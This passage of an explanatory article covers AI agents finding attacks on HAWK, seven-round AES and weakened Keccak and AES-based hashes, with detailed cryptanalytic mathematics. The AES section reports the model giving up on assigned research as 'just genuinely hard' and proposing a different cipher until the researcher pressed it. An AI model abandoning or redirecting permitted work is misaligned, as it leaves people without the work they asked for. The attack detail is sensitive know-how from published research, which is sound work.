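The rough estimate of the work comes from a standard formula, 2^(0.292β) for a search in dimension β. For HAWK-256, Anthropic gives the earlier estimate as 2^64, while the paper gives 2^62. The new attack's estimate of 2^38 is about 67 million times lower than Anthropic's figure and about 17 million times lower than the paper's. The formula leaves out constant factors, so 2^38 is too low as a prediction of real computing time.

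The two columns of totals differ because they assume different numbers of searches in different dimensions. The proven bound has to hold in the worst case, so for HAWK-512 it allows for up to 2^21.9 (about four million) searches in 257 dimensions. The designers' usual method counts only *n* searches, which is 512 for HAWK-512, and predicts that about 205 dimensions would be enough (432 for HAWK-1024). The proven bound therefore probably understates the improvement. The common description of the attack as halving HAWK's security in bits fits the usual estimates much better than the proven bounds.

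The attack is still exponential, and Anthropic says that HAWK remains impractical to attack at the larger sizes. That is clearly right for HAWK-1024, but I'm less comfortable about HAWK-512, since Aumasson would call a cipher broken at 2^80 operations. None of these totals includes the time needed for memory access, which could make a real attack much slower, and Straznickas and Weis haven't attempted one.

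Doubling the parameters would restore the lost security, but it would also remove the main reason to use HAWK. One participant on NIST's mailing list pointed out that a HAWK-1024 key and signature together already took about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, a standard scheme, according to a summary of the discussion by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers, who had known since June, withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

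Other lattice schemes don't automatically have this weakness. Falcon, a related signature scheme, uses the same number system, so τ exists there too. But Falcon doesn't publish the matrix of lengths that supplies the second condition, and its secret matrix has a large determinant instead of 1. A HAWK-like scheme could avoid τ by using a number system built from powers of an odd prime, but the weaker construction with complex conjugation would still apply. Straznickas and Weis estimate that this construction would cut the dimension of the search by a little over a quarter.

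### Recovering a HAWK-256 key

The program that recovers HAWK-256 keys first solves the linear equations to build the 256-dimensional lattice. It then runs BKZ with blocks of up to 44 dimensions, followed by a sieve, which combines large numbers of lattice vectors to produce shorter ones. The sieve goes up to 118 dimensions and takes most of the running time.

A sieve finds some of the shortest vectors long before it finds them all, and the first ones are probably not ±*V*. The program needs only two of these wrong vectors, because any two that aren't negatives of each other give a further set of linear equations. The solutions form a 128-dimensional lattice in which ±*V* are the only shortest vectors, and BKZ finds them with blocks of at most 24.

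The program also avoids the last large search. The points that *V* leaves in place correspond to a HAWK key of half the size, so the program attacks that key in the same way, then one of a quarter the size, and so on down to lists of four numbers. The second level needs blocks of at most 16, and the lower levels need only LLL, a faster and weaker method than BKZ. Straznickas and Weis don't prove that this shortcut always works, but it succeeded in every attempt.

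They recovered secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. They attacked one of them twice and got different secret keys, and HAWK's official software accepted signatures made with both. The Hacker News reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, or about 355 core-hours. At five nanoseconds per operation, that is close to 2^48 operations, roughly a thousand times the 2^38 in the table. On smaller keys, a single core needed 19 seconds for lists of 64 numbers and 8.6 minutes for lists of 128.

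The program doesn't recover the random seed the owner used to generate the key, but a forger only needs a key that signs.

### How the agents found it

Anthropic's operator had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattices. The agents began with an extensive literature review and then, according to Anthropic, turned to mathematical reasoning and computer experiments. Two workers then investigated what became the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that they had an attack. The model then wrote a test program that ran the attack from start to finish, partly to convince the operator.

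Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours, so the $100,000 for model use comes to around $1,700 an hour. Anthropic says the work took a week but doesn't say how many hours the researcher put in. It published the model's reasoning for a crucial part of the AES work but not for HAWK, so outsiders can't tell what the first worker's objection was or how close the run came to missing the attack.

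Straznickas and Weis write that AI assisted in most of the mathematical discoveries and that their own part was mainly to direct, organize and verify the work. They thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit earlier researchers properly, which they say is harder when AI has done much of the work. It is difficult to judge what the model added without knowing exactly what came from earlier research.

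### Independent checks and rival attacks

Because the attack is working code, other people could check it fairly quickly. Qtonic Quantum reports that a cryptographer on the mailing list confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement. HAWK's designers also confirmed it. In the first days, The Hacker News looked for an independent run of the full HAWK-256 recovery but didn't find one. Straznickas and Weis submitted their paper to the IACR's ePrint archive, where cryptographers share new work, on 3 August.

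By then the archive already had a rival attack. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, by Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), arrived on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. It builds on the quaternion work, which both had co-authored. A quaternion has four parts, the first of which is an ordinary number. The attack looks for a secret quaternion α through the map *x* → α*x*α⁻¹, which leaves the first part of *x* unchanged. So an attacker can drop that quarter of the lattice and search only the other three quarters.

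With Ducas's method adapted to this lattice, the searches for HAWK-512 take place in 385 dimensions, fewer than the designers' estimate of 452 but far more than Anthropic's 257. By the rough formula, one search would take about 2^112 operations, compared with 2^132 in 452 dimensions and 2^75 in 257. However, the first part of the quaternion method applies to a wider class of lattices than HAWK's.

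Mureau and Pellet-Mary programmed only the second stage of their attack. It succeeded in about 20 seconds on every test with lists of 64 numbers. With lists of 128, it succeeded in three of ten tests, and software errors stopped the rest. They also mention a third attack, by Hengyi Luo, which needs searches of the same size as theirs. All three attacks lead to grids with steps of length 1 and √2, though Luo's has one extra step of length 2. Mureau and Pellet-Mary suspect that the methods are related in a way nobody has yet worked out.

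Qtonic Quantum describes another attack from the same mailing-list discussion. A researcher produced it with GPT-5.6. It used different mathematics from Anthropic's attack and was weaker, but its draft was dated 17 July, before Anthropic's announcement. This may well be Luo's attack, since Mureau and Pellet-Mary list only two concurrent works. If so, there were three attacks in about two weeks, and at least two of the attacks involved AI.

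None of these papers reduces the dimension below Anthropic's *n*/2 + 1. Straznickas and Weis tried to halve it again by moving the boundary between the two blocks in Ducas's method, but the method stalled before it found the axes. They leave open whether further structure in the lattice would allow a better attack.

### Whether recombining known tools is discovery

The cryptographer Matthew Green sees the attack as a more thorough application of existing tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. The paper largely supports this view. Ducas had already developed the method for finding the axes, Bambury and Nguyen had shown how to measure its progress, and van Gent and Pulles had shown how to get from a symmetry to a key. The operation τ is standard in number theory.

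The earlier papers didn't contain the lattice in which to look for *V*. Someone had to notice that the two conditions on *V* become linear, that *V* is always among the shortest solutions, and that the resulting lattice has a shape to which Ducas's method almost applies, and then repair his proof. None of these steps looks especially deep in hindsight, but experts with good reason to look for them missed them for a year after van Gent and Pulles explained how useful such a symmetry would be.

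HAWK's designers and their colleagues were impressed but measured. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says only "one modest step" was missing from his work with Pulles. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. In support, the university adds that a human reached similar results later the same week.

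The rival attacks partly support Ducas, since they suggest that HAWK would probably have lost some of its security in 2026 even without Anthropic. But the human result that can be checked, from Mureau and Pellet-Mary, would have reduced the dimension for HAWK-512 by only about 15%, compared with 43% for Anthropic's attack. It's hard to say whether the smaller loss would also have led the designers to withdraw.

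I think the attack counts as a discovery by the standard that cryptographers apply to one another. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with a theorem that Kani had proved in 1997, and nobody thinks less of their attack for that. If anything, the comparison favours Castryck and Decru, because nobody had published that a theorem of that kind would break SIKE, while van Gent and Pulles had already described what to look for in HAWK.

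Ducas's point about direction is therefore the more serious limit on what the HAWK case can prove. The agents had some choice of route, because the operator didn't know enough about lattices to pick one for them. But people had already described at least three routes (quaternions, real number systems and automorphisms) in literature the agents could read.

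## Searching for a new idea: seven-round AES

No paper had described a missing piece for seven-round AES, the way van Gent and Pulles had for HAWK. The best existing attack dated from 2013, and Claude Mythos Preview at first considered the problem too hard to be worth trying. It later found a way to make that attack 200 to 800 times faster in theory. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, gives the full details.

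### One round of AES

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square of four rows and four columns. Each round has four steps:

1. SubBytes replaces every byte with its entry in a fixed table of 256 values, the S-box.
2. ShiftRows moves the second row one place to the left, the third row two places and the fourth row three. Bytes that fall off the left end return on the right.
3. MixColumns replaces the four bytes of each column with four different combinations of them.
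4. AddRoundKey combines the block with 16 bytes derived from the key, using XOR, which adds bits without carrying.

There is one extra key addition before the first round, and the last round leaves out MixColumns.

If two messages differ in a single byte, MixColumns spreads the difference to a column of four bytes. In the next round, ShiftRows sends those four bytes to four different columns, and MixColumns spreads the difference to the whole block.

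The S-box is the only step that makes differences hard to predict. It treats bytes as elements of a finite field, a system of 256 numbers in which addition is XOR and every number except 0 has a reciprocal. The S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte (0 stays 0), mixes the bits of the result with a fixed linear rule, L, and XORs a constant. The new attack exploits this formula, which AES's designers chose because it provably resists differential cryptanalysis well.

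### Meeting in the middle

Suppose a system encrypts a message twice, using two separate 64-bit keys. In a meet-in-the-middle attack, an attacker who knows a message and its ciphertext encrypts the message under every possible first key and stores the results. The attacker then decrypts the ciphertext under every possible second key and looks for a match. This takes about 2^65 operations instead of 2^128, but requires storing 2^64 blocks.

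AES doesn't divide so neatly, but Demirci and Selçuk found a useful table for it in 2008. They took 256 messages that differed only in one byte, which ran through every value, and recorded one byte of each result after four rounds, giving a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 such lists, but they showed that 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the list, so at most 2^200 can occur. An attacker can compute a table of those lists in advance without knowing the key.

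In the seven-round attack, one round comes before these four and two come after. The attacker guesses enough of the outer round keys to work out what enters and leaves the middle, then looks up the resulting list in the table. The right guess always gives a list in the table, and a wrong guess almost never does. But building a table of 2^200 entries takes far more work than trying every 128-bit key, so the attack was useful only against AES with 256-bit keys.

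In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir reduced the table to 2^127 entries. They stored lists only for messages that belong to a special pair, whose difference spreads from one byte to four to 16 and then shrinks back to four and to one. Tracing the difference forwards from the start gives about 2^32 possible differences entering the middle S-boxes, and tracing it backwards from the end gives about 2^32 possible differences leaving them. Once the differences entering and leaving an S-box are fixed, only one input fits on average. The 16 bytes in the middle can therefore take 2^64 values instead of 2^128, but the attacker must collect enough chosen messages for such a pair to turn up by chance. The whole attack took 2^116 operations, compared with 2^128 for exhaustive search.

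In the same paper, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir removed one of the guesses. That key byte affects only the order of the list, so they ignored the order and recorded how often each value occurs. The lists 7, 2, 7 and 2, 7, 7 then count as the same. This left nine key bytes to guess: four from the key added before the first round, four from the last round key, and one combination of bytes from the second-to-last round key.

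Derbez, Fouque and Jean improved both parts in 2013. They showed that ten bytes are enough to determine a table entry if the message belongs to a special pair. For each pair, a group of four key bytes has only about 2^8 possible values instead of 2^32. The two groups and the unrestricted ninth byte therefore give 2^8 × 2^8 × 2^8 = 2^24 guesses per pair.

They then allowed one more byte in the difference pattern. This cut the number of chosen messages from 2^113 to 2^105 but enlarged the table and left 2^72 candidate pairs to check. Each pair requires 2^24 guesses, which makes 2^96 guesses in all. Each guess takes about as much work as eight encryptions, so the total work is about 2^99 encryptions.

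### Which attack is the baseline

The figure of 200 to 800 times refers to this last version, which needs 2^105 chosen messages and 2^99 time. Other figures for seven-round AES-128 exist, partly because Derbez, Fouque and Jean offered a second version that uses fewer messages and more memory. The notes that Anthropic's agents worked from list that second version, along with an older type of attack that happens to need 2^105 messages too.

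| Attack on seven-round AES-128 | Chosen messages | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible differential | 2^105 | 2^106.88 | 2^74 |
| Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir (2010) | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| Derbez, Fouque and Jean (2013), the baseline | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| Derbez, Fouque and Jean, balanced version | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
| Nasr and Carlini (2026) | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | About 2^89 |
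| Nasr and Carlini, balanced version | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 | 2^96.1 |

The 2013 attack and the new one both succeed about 63% of the time. That is the chance of getting at least one special pair when the attacker collects enough messages to get one on average.

### The Möbius Bridge

The new attack avoids guessing the ninth key byte. After guessing the other eight, the attacker can work backwards from the ciphertexts almost to the end of the four middle rounds, with one S-box and one unknown key byte remaining. In the 2013 attack, the attacker tries all 256 values of that byte, undoing the S-box and looking up the result each time. The new attack needs only one lookup because it uses the Möbius Bridge, a fingerprint of the list that is the same for every value of the key byte.

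The algebra also works with ordinary fractions if the S-box simply replaces *x* with 1/*x*. Suppose four values inside the cipher are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the first is the reference. The table contains only the differences from the reference, which are 1, 2 and 4, because the values themselves depend on the key.

On the ciphertext side, the S-box turns the four values into 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6, and the cipher adds an unknown key number, say 5, to each. The attacker subtracts each of the last three results from the first. The 5 cancels, leaving 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3, whose reciprocals are 6, 4 and 3.

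On the table side, the reciprocals of the differences are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying these by 4 and adding 2 gives 6, 4 and 3. In general, if the reference is *s* and a difference is *d*, then

1 / (1/*s* − 1/(*s* + *d*)) = *s*²/*d* + *s*.

The key number has disappeared. The attacker still doesn't know *s*, but *s* only stretches and shifts the list. To remove both effects, the attacker subtracts the smallest number in each list from every number in it, then divides the results by the largest of them. The list 6, 4, 3 becomes 3, 1, 0 and then 1, 1/3, 0. The list 1, 1/2, 1/4 becomes 3/4, 1/4, 0 and then also 1, 1/3, 0.

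The fingerprint would be the same if the key number were 9, if the reference were 1 and the differences were unchanged, or if the numbers came in another order. But it still distinguishes table entries, since the differences 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 1/4, 0.

In AES, the list has 255 differences, and all the arithmetic takes place in the field of 256 numbers. Once the key byte has cancelled, the attacker can also undo L, because it is linear and public. Mathematicians call a map built from additions, multiplications and reciprocals a Möbius transformation, which explains the name.

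A finite field has no smallest or largest number, so the attacker needs another way to remove the stretch and the shift. Nasr and Carlini describe two methods. The first adds up powers of the differences between all pairs of numbers in the list and takes ratios of these sums. The second uses sums of powers to move the list to a standard position, much as in the example.

The formula fails for about two values in a typical list because AES defines the reciprocal of 0 as 0. Both sides therefore compute a second fingerprint with an extra zero in the list, and one of the two will match. This fails only when the reference value is 0, about one time in 256, so the attacker needs very slightly more data.

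A fingerprint of 12 bytes also produces about 2^80 accidental matches over the whole attack. Each table entry contains enough information to rebuild its full list, so the attacker can eliminate the false matches in about 2^84 operations. Recovering the rest of the key takes only another 2^44.6 operations.

The method removes the guess for the ninth byte because a single S-box separates that byte from the end of the middle rounds. It can't remove any of the eight remaining guesses because each of the other unknown bytes passes through MixColumns, which blends it with three others.

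### Why the gain is 200 to 800 times

Removing a guess with 256 possible values cuts the number of guesses from 2^96 to 2^88. This would make the attack 256 times faster if the new fingerprint took no longer to compute than the old one. However, a list of 255 numbers has 32,385 pairs, and the ratio method needs 13 different sums over all of them, or about 2^19 steps per guess. Computed this way, the attack would have a time complexity of 2^99.7, slightly higher than that of the 2013 attack.

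Most of the remaining work therefore went into reducing the computation needed for the fingerprint. The biggest reduction comes from rewriting sums over pairs of numbers as sums over single numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, the squared differences between 6, 4 and 3 are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. Multiplying the sum of the squares by three and subtracting the square of the sum gives the same total: 3 × 61 − 13² = 14. A similar rule holds in the finite field. With a precomputed table of powers, the attacker can update all the sums with one lookup per number.

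This reduces the work to about 1,690 table lookups per guess, compared with 1,280 in the 2013 attack. The total becomes 2^91.4, an improvement of just under 200 times.

Several smaller improvements account for the rest. The attacker tries the possibilities in an order where consecutive ones differ in only one S-box input, so most intermediate results carry over. The attacker also stores partial decryptions to reuse them and switches to the standard-position fingerprint. Together these changes reduce the work to 395 lookups per guess and the total to 2^89.3, a reduction of about 830 times.

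These totals count an AES encryption as 160 table lookups and ignore many other operations. Nasr and Carlini therefore timed the main steps of both attacks on a real processor and scaled up the results. By this measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. Some of the new attack's savings would also speed up the older one, and with those added, the new attack is about 115 times faster. That is probably the fairest estimate of the bridge's own contribution, although the timed program left out one of the new attack's savings.

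### Getting the model to try

The agents found none of this in their early runs. According to Anthropic, Claude ended those runs by saying that five- and six-round AES was "just genuinely hard" and that the researcher would have to change the target to get a different result. Another message read, "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence".

This forecast was reasonable, since specialists had worked on AES for more than two decades and nobody had beaten the 2013 time with 2^105 messages. But the researcher hadn't asked for something easy, and the model stopped because the problem was hard.

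The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and needed a lot of prompting. Claude rewrote its harness in response, and the agents then made some progress on six rounds. The researcher next asked why Claude wasn't attacking seven rounds.

Over the next three days, Claude produced several hundred million tokens and received three more substantive messages from the researcher. A few hours in, it was still trying simple attacks, and the researcher told it to look for new ones, as a top researcher would. The next morning, it proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher refused and said the result had to be worth publishing. That night, the researcher sent a last message asking for "proper research" and difficult findings instead of easy ones.

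The bridge appeared at the end of the three days. A few more days of refinement brought the total to a billion output tokens. The project's bill was roughly $100,000, or about $100 per million output tokens, including the cost of what the agents read. The bill doesn't show what a similar search of another cipher would cost, since many such searches might find nothing.

Nasr and Carlini say the model made these improvements completely autonomously. That seems fair for the mathematics, since none of the published messages contains any cryptography. It is less fair for the search, because a person picked AES, as *An improved attack on 7-round AES* also stresses, and then kept the model working on it. Without the messages, the search would probably have ended at the first refusal or moved to another cipher on the second day.

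### What the agent tried and rejected

Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) records the run that produced the idea. Mythos Preview rewrote the transcript for clarity, so the original reasoning was probably messier. The rewritten version keeps every action but summarizes the programs and their output.

The agent was told to act as an inventor and devise a new family of attacks on six-round AES, comparable in importance to differential cryptanalysis. It had 24 hours and 30 processor cores. It could not use five known families of attack, including those based on large precomputed tables. It had to find a new kind of object to track through the rounds, as differential cryptanalysis tracks pairs of messages. An object that kept some structure for four rounds would count as a success even if it didn't lead to an attack.

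Earlier agents had tried about 200 variants of known attacks on six rounds, and none was an improvement. Their notes were largely arguments that particular approaches couldn't work. In six reports, they had found that integral attacks on seven rounds take at least as long as trying every key. One agent had checked all 16 positions for a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds and found that they all required the same number of key guesses. An agent that took this to rule out any better meet-in-the-middle attack would have missed the bridge, which removes a guess by changing the fingerprint, not the position.

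The agent noticed that four earlier inventors had all worked with XORs, counts of values or similar quantities. None had tracked anything based on multiplication in the finite field. The agent then considered a long list of candidates and rejected nearly all of them.

For example, the model considered counting the messages that AES encrypts to themselves, but decided that the count would depend on an arbitrary way of matching inputs with outputs. It also considered treating the block as a matrix and tracking its rank, which MixColumns preserves but ShiftRows doesn't. It considered using the ratio of two bytes instead of their XOR, but remembered that other researchers had published this idea in 2002.

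A more promising idea was to track the XOR and the product of two bytes together, because both change predictably when the S-box takes reciprocals. The agent then realized that this discards no information. If two ordinary numbers add up to 7 and multiply to 12, they must be 3 and 4. In the same way, the XOR and the product determine the two bytes, so the method would amount to tracking the original pair.

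The agent settled on the cross-ratio, a quantity calculated from four numbers:

(*a* − *c*)(*b* − *d*) / ((*a* − *d*)(*b* − *c*)).

The cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 8/5. Their reciprocals, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, have the same cross-ratio, and adding the same number to all four doesn't change it either. Adding an unknown key byte therefore preserves the cross-ratio of four bytes, and so does taking the reciprocal in the S-box. L doesn't preserve it, and neither does MixColumns when more than one byte of a column varies.

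From this, the agent predicted that the four bytes in a column would share a cross-ratio for exactly two rounds. The pattern held in all 1,000 of its trials with random keys, and disappeared from the third round on. In a separate test, applying L just once made the cross-ratio almost random.

The statistics seemed to show a strong signal in rounds three to six because the agent had compared them with the wrong baseline, a mistake it noticed almost at once. Four random bytes sometimes include two equal ones, which makes certain cross-ratios more common. The program had also used 255, a legitimate value, as its error code. When the agent calculated by hand how often each value should occur by chance, the results matched and the signal disappeared. It also noted that the supposed signal had been about as strong after six rounds as after three, whereas a real one should weaken.

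The idea covered only two of the four rounds in the brief, so the agent tried to extend it. It worked backwards from the ciphertext, looked for quantities that L would also preserve, and studied sets of four bytes whose XOR is zero. It recognized this last idea as higher-order differential cryptanalysis, an existing technique, and moved on to other objects.

The cross-ratio and the bridge depend on the same property of reciprocals. The cross-ratio could not be followed through many rounds because L scrambles it in every round. The bridge has to cross only one S-box, where the attacker can undo L. The bridge also improves a table-based attack, one of the types the brief had ruled out. That ban may have helped by pushing the agent towards unfamiliar mathematics, but it would have done harm if the agents had discarded every idea it covered.

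### A rival paper and the value of the result

*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves the same 2013 attack with the cross-ratio itself. The paper reached the IACR's ePrint archive on 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement. The improved attack needs less time and memory, both for building the table and for the lookups. The paper also uses the cross-ratio to detect three-round AES with less data, and presents another technique for four rounds. It contains so much other material that most of the work was probably done before Anthropic published.

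If so, specialists were close to the idea, much as they were with HAWK, though it wasn't necessarily obvious. Bao and colleagues call it surprising that nobody had examined how useful this well-studied property could be outside purely algebraic attacks.

The result changes nothing for people who use AES, because the attacker still needs 2^105 chosen messages and the full cipher has three more rounds. The theoretical gain is also modest. Cryptanalysts often judge an attack by the largest of its data, time and memory requirements. That figure is still 2^105, so Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that their main attack is no improvement by this standard.

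They developed the balanced version for this reason. It uses 480 tables, each for a different placement of the difference pattern, so a pair of messages has more chances to match and the attacker needs fewer messages. The attacker again guesses nine bytes but needs only 16 of the 255 differences for each table entry, so the tables take much less computation to build. The largest figure falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a reduction by a factor of about 6.5.

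Such gains are arguably worth attention because reduced-round research mostly advances in small steps. Anthropic defends this research on the usual grounds that it helps measure the security margin and may yield techniques for attacking the full cipher. The history of this attack supports the first reason better than the second. Since 2010, the best time for a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven-round AES-128 has dropped from 2^116 to about 2^89, but the record for the number of rounds attacked hasn't changed. The bridge doesn't offer an obvious way to attack an eighth round either, because it can't remove another guess. It may be more useful against other ciphers, since Bao and colleagues expect their related techniques to work on similar designs.

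Several researchers whose work the attack builds on, including Derbez, Jean, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, commented on an early draft. Nasr and Carlini still had to spend nearly a month checking the attack, which nobody can run.

The AES case is better evidence than the HAWK case that a model can find its own direction, because no paper had named the missing piece. But the literature did contain a strong hint. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir had made the table lookup independent of a key byte on the input side, which also saved a factor of 256. The bridge does the same on the output side, where the S-box makes it much harder.

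## Testing attacks on weakened versions first

Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, so Nasr and Carlini had to check it mostly on paper. The Hacker News notes that the complete key recovery ran only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. That test shows the steps work together, but a computer can try all 16.8 million such keys in about a tenth of a second, so the test provides little evidence about whether the attack saves any work. A better test would use a cipher too large for exhaustive search but small enough for the attack to finish.

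Liu and colleagues build their whole method around weakened versions of an algorithm. Their agents devise an attack on a version with few rounds or a small internal state, reduce the computation until it fits the available hardware, and run the attack until it produces a witness. Then they add a round or enlarge the state and see how much of the attack still works.

Cryptographers have long tested attacks on weakened versions of an algorithm, but usually after finishing the theory. *Collision attacks on small Keccak* (Heim, 2022) presents a collision attack on two rounds of a small hash function that takes 2^73 operations, compared with 2^80 for a plain search. This is too slow to run, so the test program attacked a toy version with a 100-bit state. Liu and colleagues say that people once took weeks to program a complicated attack, and that agents do it in hours. An agent can therefore test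 each stage of an attack before building on it.

### What a witness proves

A colliding pair proves only that two messages have the same hash. But it is also evidence that the derivation behind the attack is correct, because the search would probably never have finished if the shortcut were false.

Suppose an agent claims that a 160-bit hash can take only 2^101 different values for certain messages. Finding a collision among those messages should then take about 2^51 attempts instead of 2^80. If the agent miscounted and the hash can really take 2^121 values, the search needs about 2^61 attempts, a thousand times more than planned, and runs out of computing time. A serious bug in the program would also keep the search from finding a collision. A collision found after roughly the predicted number of attempts is therefore evidence that both the algebra and the code are correct.

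A failed search is harder to interpret because the derivation may be wrong, the program may be faulty, or the agent may be unable to write the program at all. Fluri and colleagues saw this last problem when they gave agents the published attacks on SIKE and RLCE-KEM.

A single successful search also gives only a rough idea of how many attempts an attack needs on average. Liu and colleagues predicted that one of their AES collisions would take about 2^48 attempts, and the search succeeded after 2^46.15, just over a quarter as many. If the prediction is right, a search succeeds that early or earlier about one time in four. The result wouldn't be very surprising if the true average were 2^45 or 2^49 either.

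### The six-round Keccak collision

Keccak is the hash function behind the US standard SHA-3. It uses a sponge construction, which keeps an internal state of *r* + *c* bits. Keccak XORs *r* bits of the message into *r* bits of the state, scrambles the whole state with a fixed permutation, and repeats this until it has processed the whole message. It then reads the hash from the same *r* bits of the state. The other *c* bits, called the capacity, are never directly XORed with the message or output as part of the hash.

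A decimal version could have a two-digit state, where the left digit takes in the message and the right digit is the capacity. The permutation multiplies the state by 7, adds 3 and keeps the last two digits. To hash the message 3, 8, the function starts with 00 and adds 3 to the left digit, which gives 30. The permutation turns this into 13. Adding 8 to the left digit gives 93, which the permutation turns into 54, so the hash is the left digit, 5. The attacker can set the left digit to anything before each permutation but can only influence the right digit through the permutation.

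In June 2011 the designers of Keccak, Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2011), offered prizes for solving 96 challenges on weakened versions of it, under rules given in the Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest*. Each version has a state of 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 bits, a capacity of 160 bits, and between one and 12 rounds. Half the challenges ask for a collision in a 160-bit hash. The others ask for a preimage, an input that produces a given 80-bit hash. The prize for each challenge is €10 per round.

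The first six-round Keccak collision came in 2017, for the version with a 1,600-bit state. It took about 2^50 evaluations, according to the Keccak Team's *First 6-round collision challenge solved* (2017). The 800-bit version stayed unsolved despite its smaller state. Because the capacity doesn't shrink with the state, an attacker controls only 640 bits of each block, compared with 1,440 in the larger version. The 2017 method also relied on the 160-bit hash revealing only half of a 320-bit slice of the final state, whereas the hash in the smaller version reveals the whole corresponding slice.

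Liu and colleagues' agents solved the 800-bit version by using symmetry. The state consists of 25 words of 32 bits each, and it is symmetric if the second half of every word repeats the first half. Rotating a symmetric word keeps the symmetry, just as 1010 becomes 0101, and so does combining symmetric words with each other. Only adding the round constant, a fixed number that differs from round to round, breaks the symmetry. If the state stayed symmetric to the end, the 160-bit hash would have only 80 free bits, and a collision would take about 2^40 attempts.

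The agents began with symmetric messages, as earlier attacks of this type did. The constants spoiled the symmetry so quickly that the best attack took 2^79.63 operations, barely fewer than the 2^80.33 for a plain search. Following a difference between two messages through the rounds took over 2^114. After the human prompt described earlier, the agents looked instead for asymmetric messages whose irregularities cancel those that the constants add, so that the state becomes symmetric after exactly three rounds.

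A symmetric state has to meet 400 one-bit conditions. A message has 638 free bits, so in principle about 2^238 messages qualify, far more than the attack needs. Finding them is difficult because the conditions contain products of unknown bits, and every round can double the number of bits multiplied together. The agents restricted some inputs so that the products disappeared. For example, if *x* is fixed at 1, the product *xy* is just *y*. This kept the first two rounds linear and left only four quadratic equations for the third.

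In the last three rounds the constants break the symmetry again, but the asymmetry spreads slowly enough that the hash can take only 2^101 values. A collision therefore takes about 2^50.83 attempts. Each attempt takes less work than a full six-round hash, so the total work equals 2^49.46 hashes, about two billion times fewer than a plain search. At five nanoseconds per hash, this would take one processor core 45 days.

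Storing every hash would take around 40 petabytes, so the agents used an established method in which each hash determines the next message to try. This produces long chains, of which the computers store only the endpoints. Two chains that reach the same hash continue identically to the same endpoint, so the program can retrace them to find where they met. Chains can also merge when two different hashes lead to the same message. The Referees had predicted these false matches, and the agents handled them by keeping several chains for each endpoint.

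The search produced two messages that differ in 236 of their 638 bits and have the same 160-bit hash. Anyone can check the match in well under a second. The Keccak Team confirmed the solution and credited it to nine people. One of them, Xiaoen Lin, had helped solve a five-round preimage challenge in 2025 with a method that also uses symmetric states. Liu and colleagues say that people did little beyond choosing targets, supplying computers and occasionally reframing a problem. That may be accurate, but the people who reframed problems had access to unusual expertise.

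The Keccak Team also announced that Stefan Kölbl of Google had found a six-round collision for the even smaller 400-bit version. His attack took about 2^58 evaluations, several hundred times as many as the attack on the 800-bit version.

### Why an AES hash collision doesn't recover a key

Liu and colleagues' agents then attacked hash functions built from AES. In Matyas–Meyer–Oseas (MMO) mode, AES encrypts the next message block using the current hash value as the key, and the XOR of the block and its encryption becomes the new hash value. Davies–Meyer (DM) mode swaps the roles, so AES encrypts the current hash value using the message block as the key.

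With the toy cipher from the beginning and the public key *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, a hash can be defined as the last digit of the sum of the message and its encryption. The message 3 encrypts to 5 and the message 5 encrypts to 3, so both hash to 8. Because every part of the hash is public, anyone can find this collision without querying an oracle, but it doesn't help against a cipher whose key somebody else has chosen.

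The main result is a collision for seven-round AES in MMO mode. It is a "semi-free-start" collision, which means that the attacker also picks the initial hash value and therefore the key. The attacker can then choose convenient values in the middle of the cipher and calculate outwards in both directions. By contrast, someone trying to recover a seven-round AES key sees only the cipher's inputs and outputs, and needs the key's owner to encrypt an enormous number of chosen messages. The result also gives the attacker more freedom than a usual attack on hashing, because a real hash function fixes its initial value in advance.

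Fixing the differences entering and leaving an AES S-box leaves only two or four possible inputs. Any function looks linear when restricted to two inputs, because a straight line passes through any two points, and the same holds for the sets of four inputs that occur in AES. The agents used this to turn the conditions on 35 S-boxes into linear equations. The S-boxes where the two messages agree, and those that AES uses to derive its round keys, remained nonlinear. The agents chose the pattern of differences so that they had to deal with only seven of these, which a small meet-in-the-middle search could handle.

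This reduced the work from 2^56 in the best earlier attack of this type to about 2^32, a factor of 16 million. A laptop found the collision in 9.2 seconds, counting only the successful batch. The total of 9.9 billion pairs tried includes a second batch.

The attack is harder when the initial value is fixed. The agents used a value derived from the hash function SHAKE-256, so that nobody could tailor it to the attack. They reached six rounds and needed a computing cluster to do it. The two colliding messages differ in only two of their 16 bytes.

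### Thirteen results and their cost

The table lists all thirteen results. "Free start" means that the attacker picks the initial value.

| Target | Result | Best practical result before |
|---|---|---|
| Keccak, 800-bit state, 6 rounds | Collision, 2^49.46 hashes | None |
| Keccak, 800-bit state, 5 rounds | Collision, equal-length messages | Unequal lengths |
| Keccak, 1,600-bit state, 6 rounds | Collision, equal lengths, 2^38.52 hashes | 2^50, unequal lengths |
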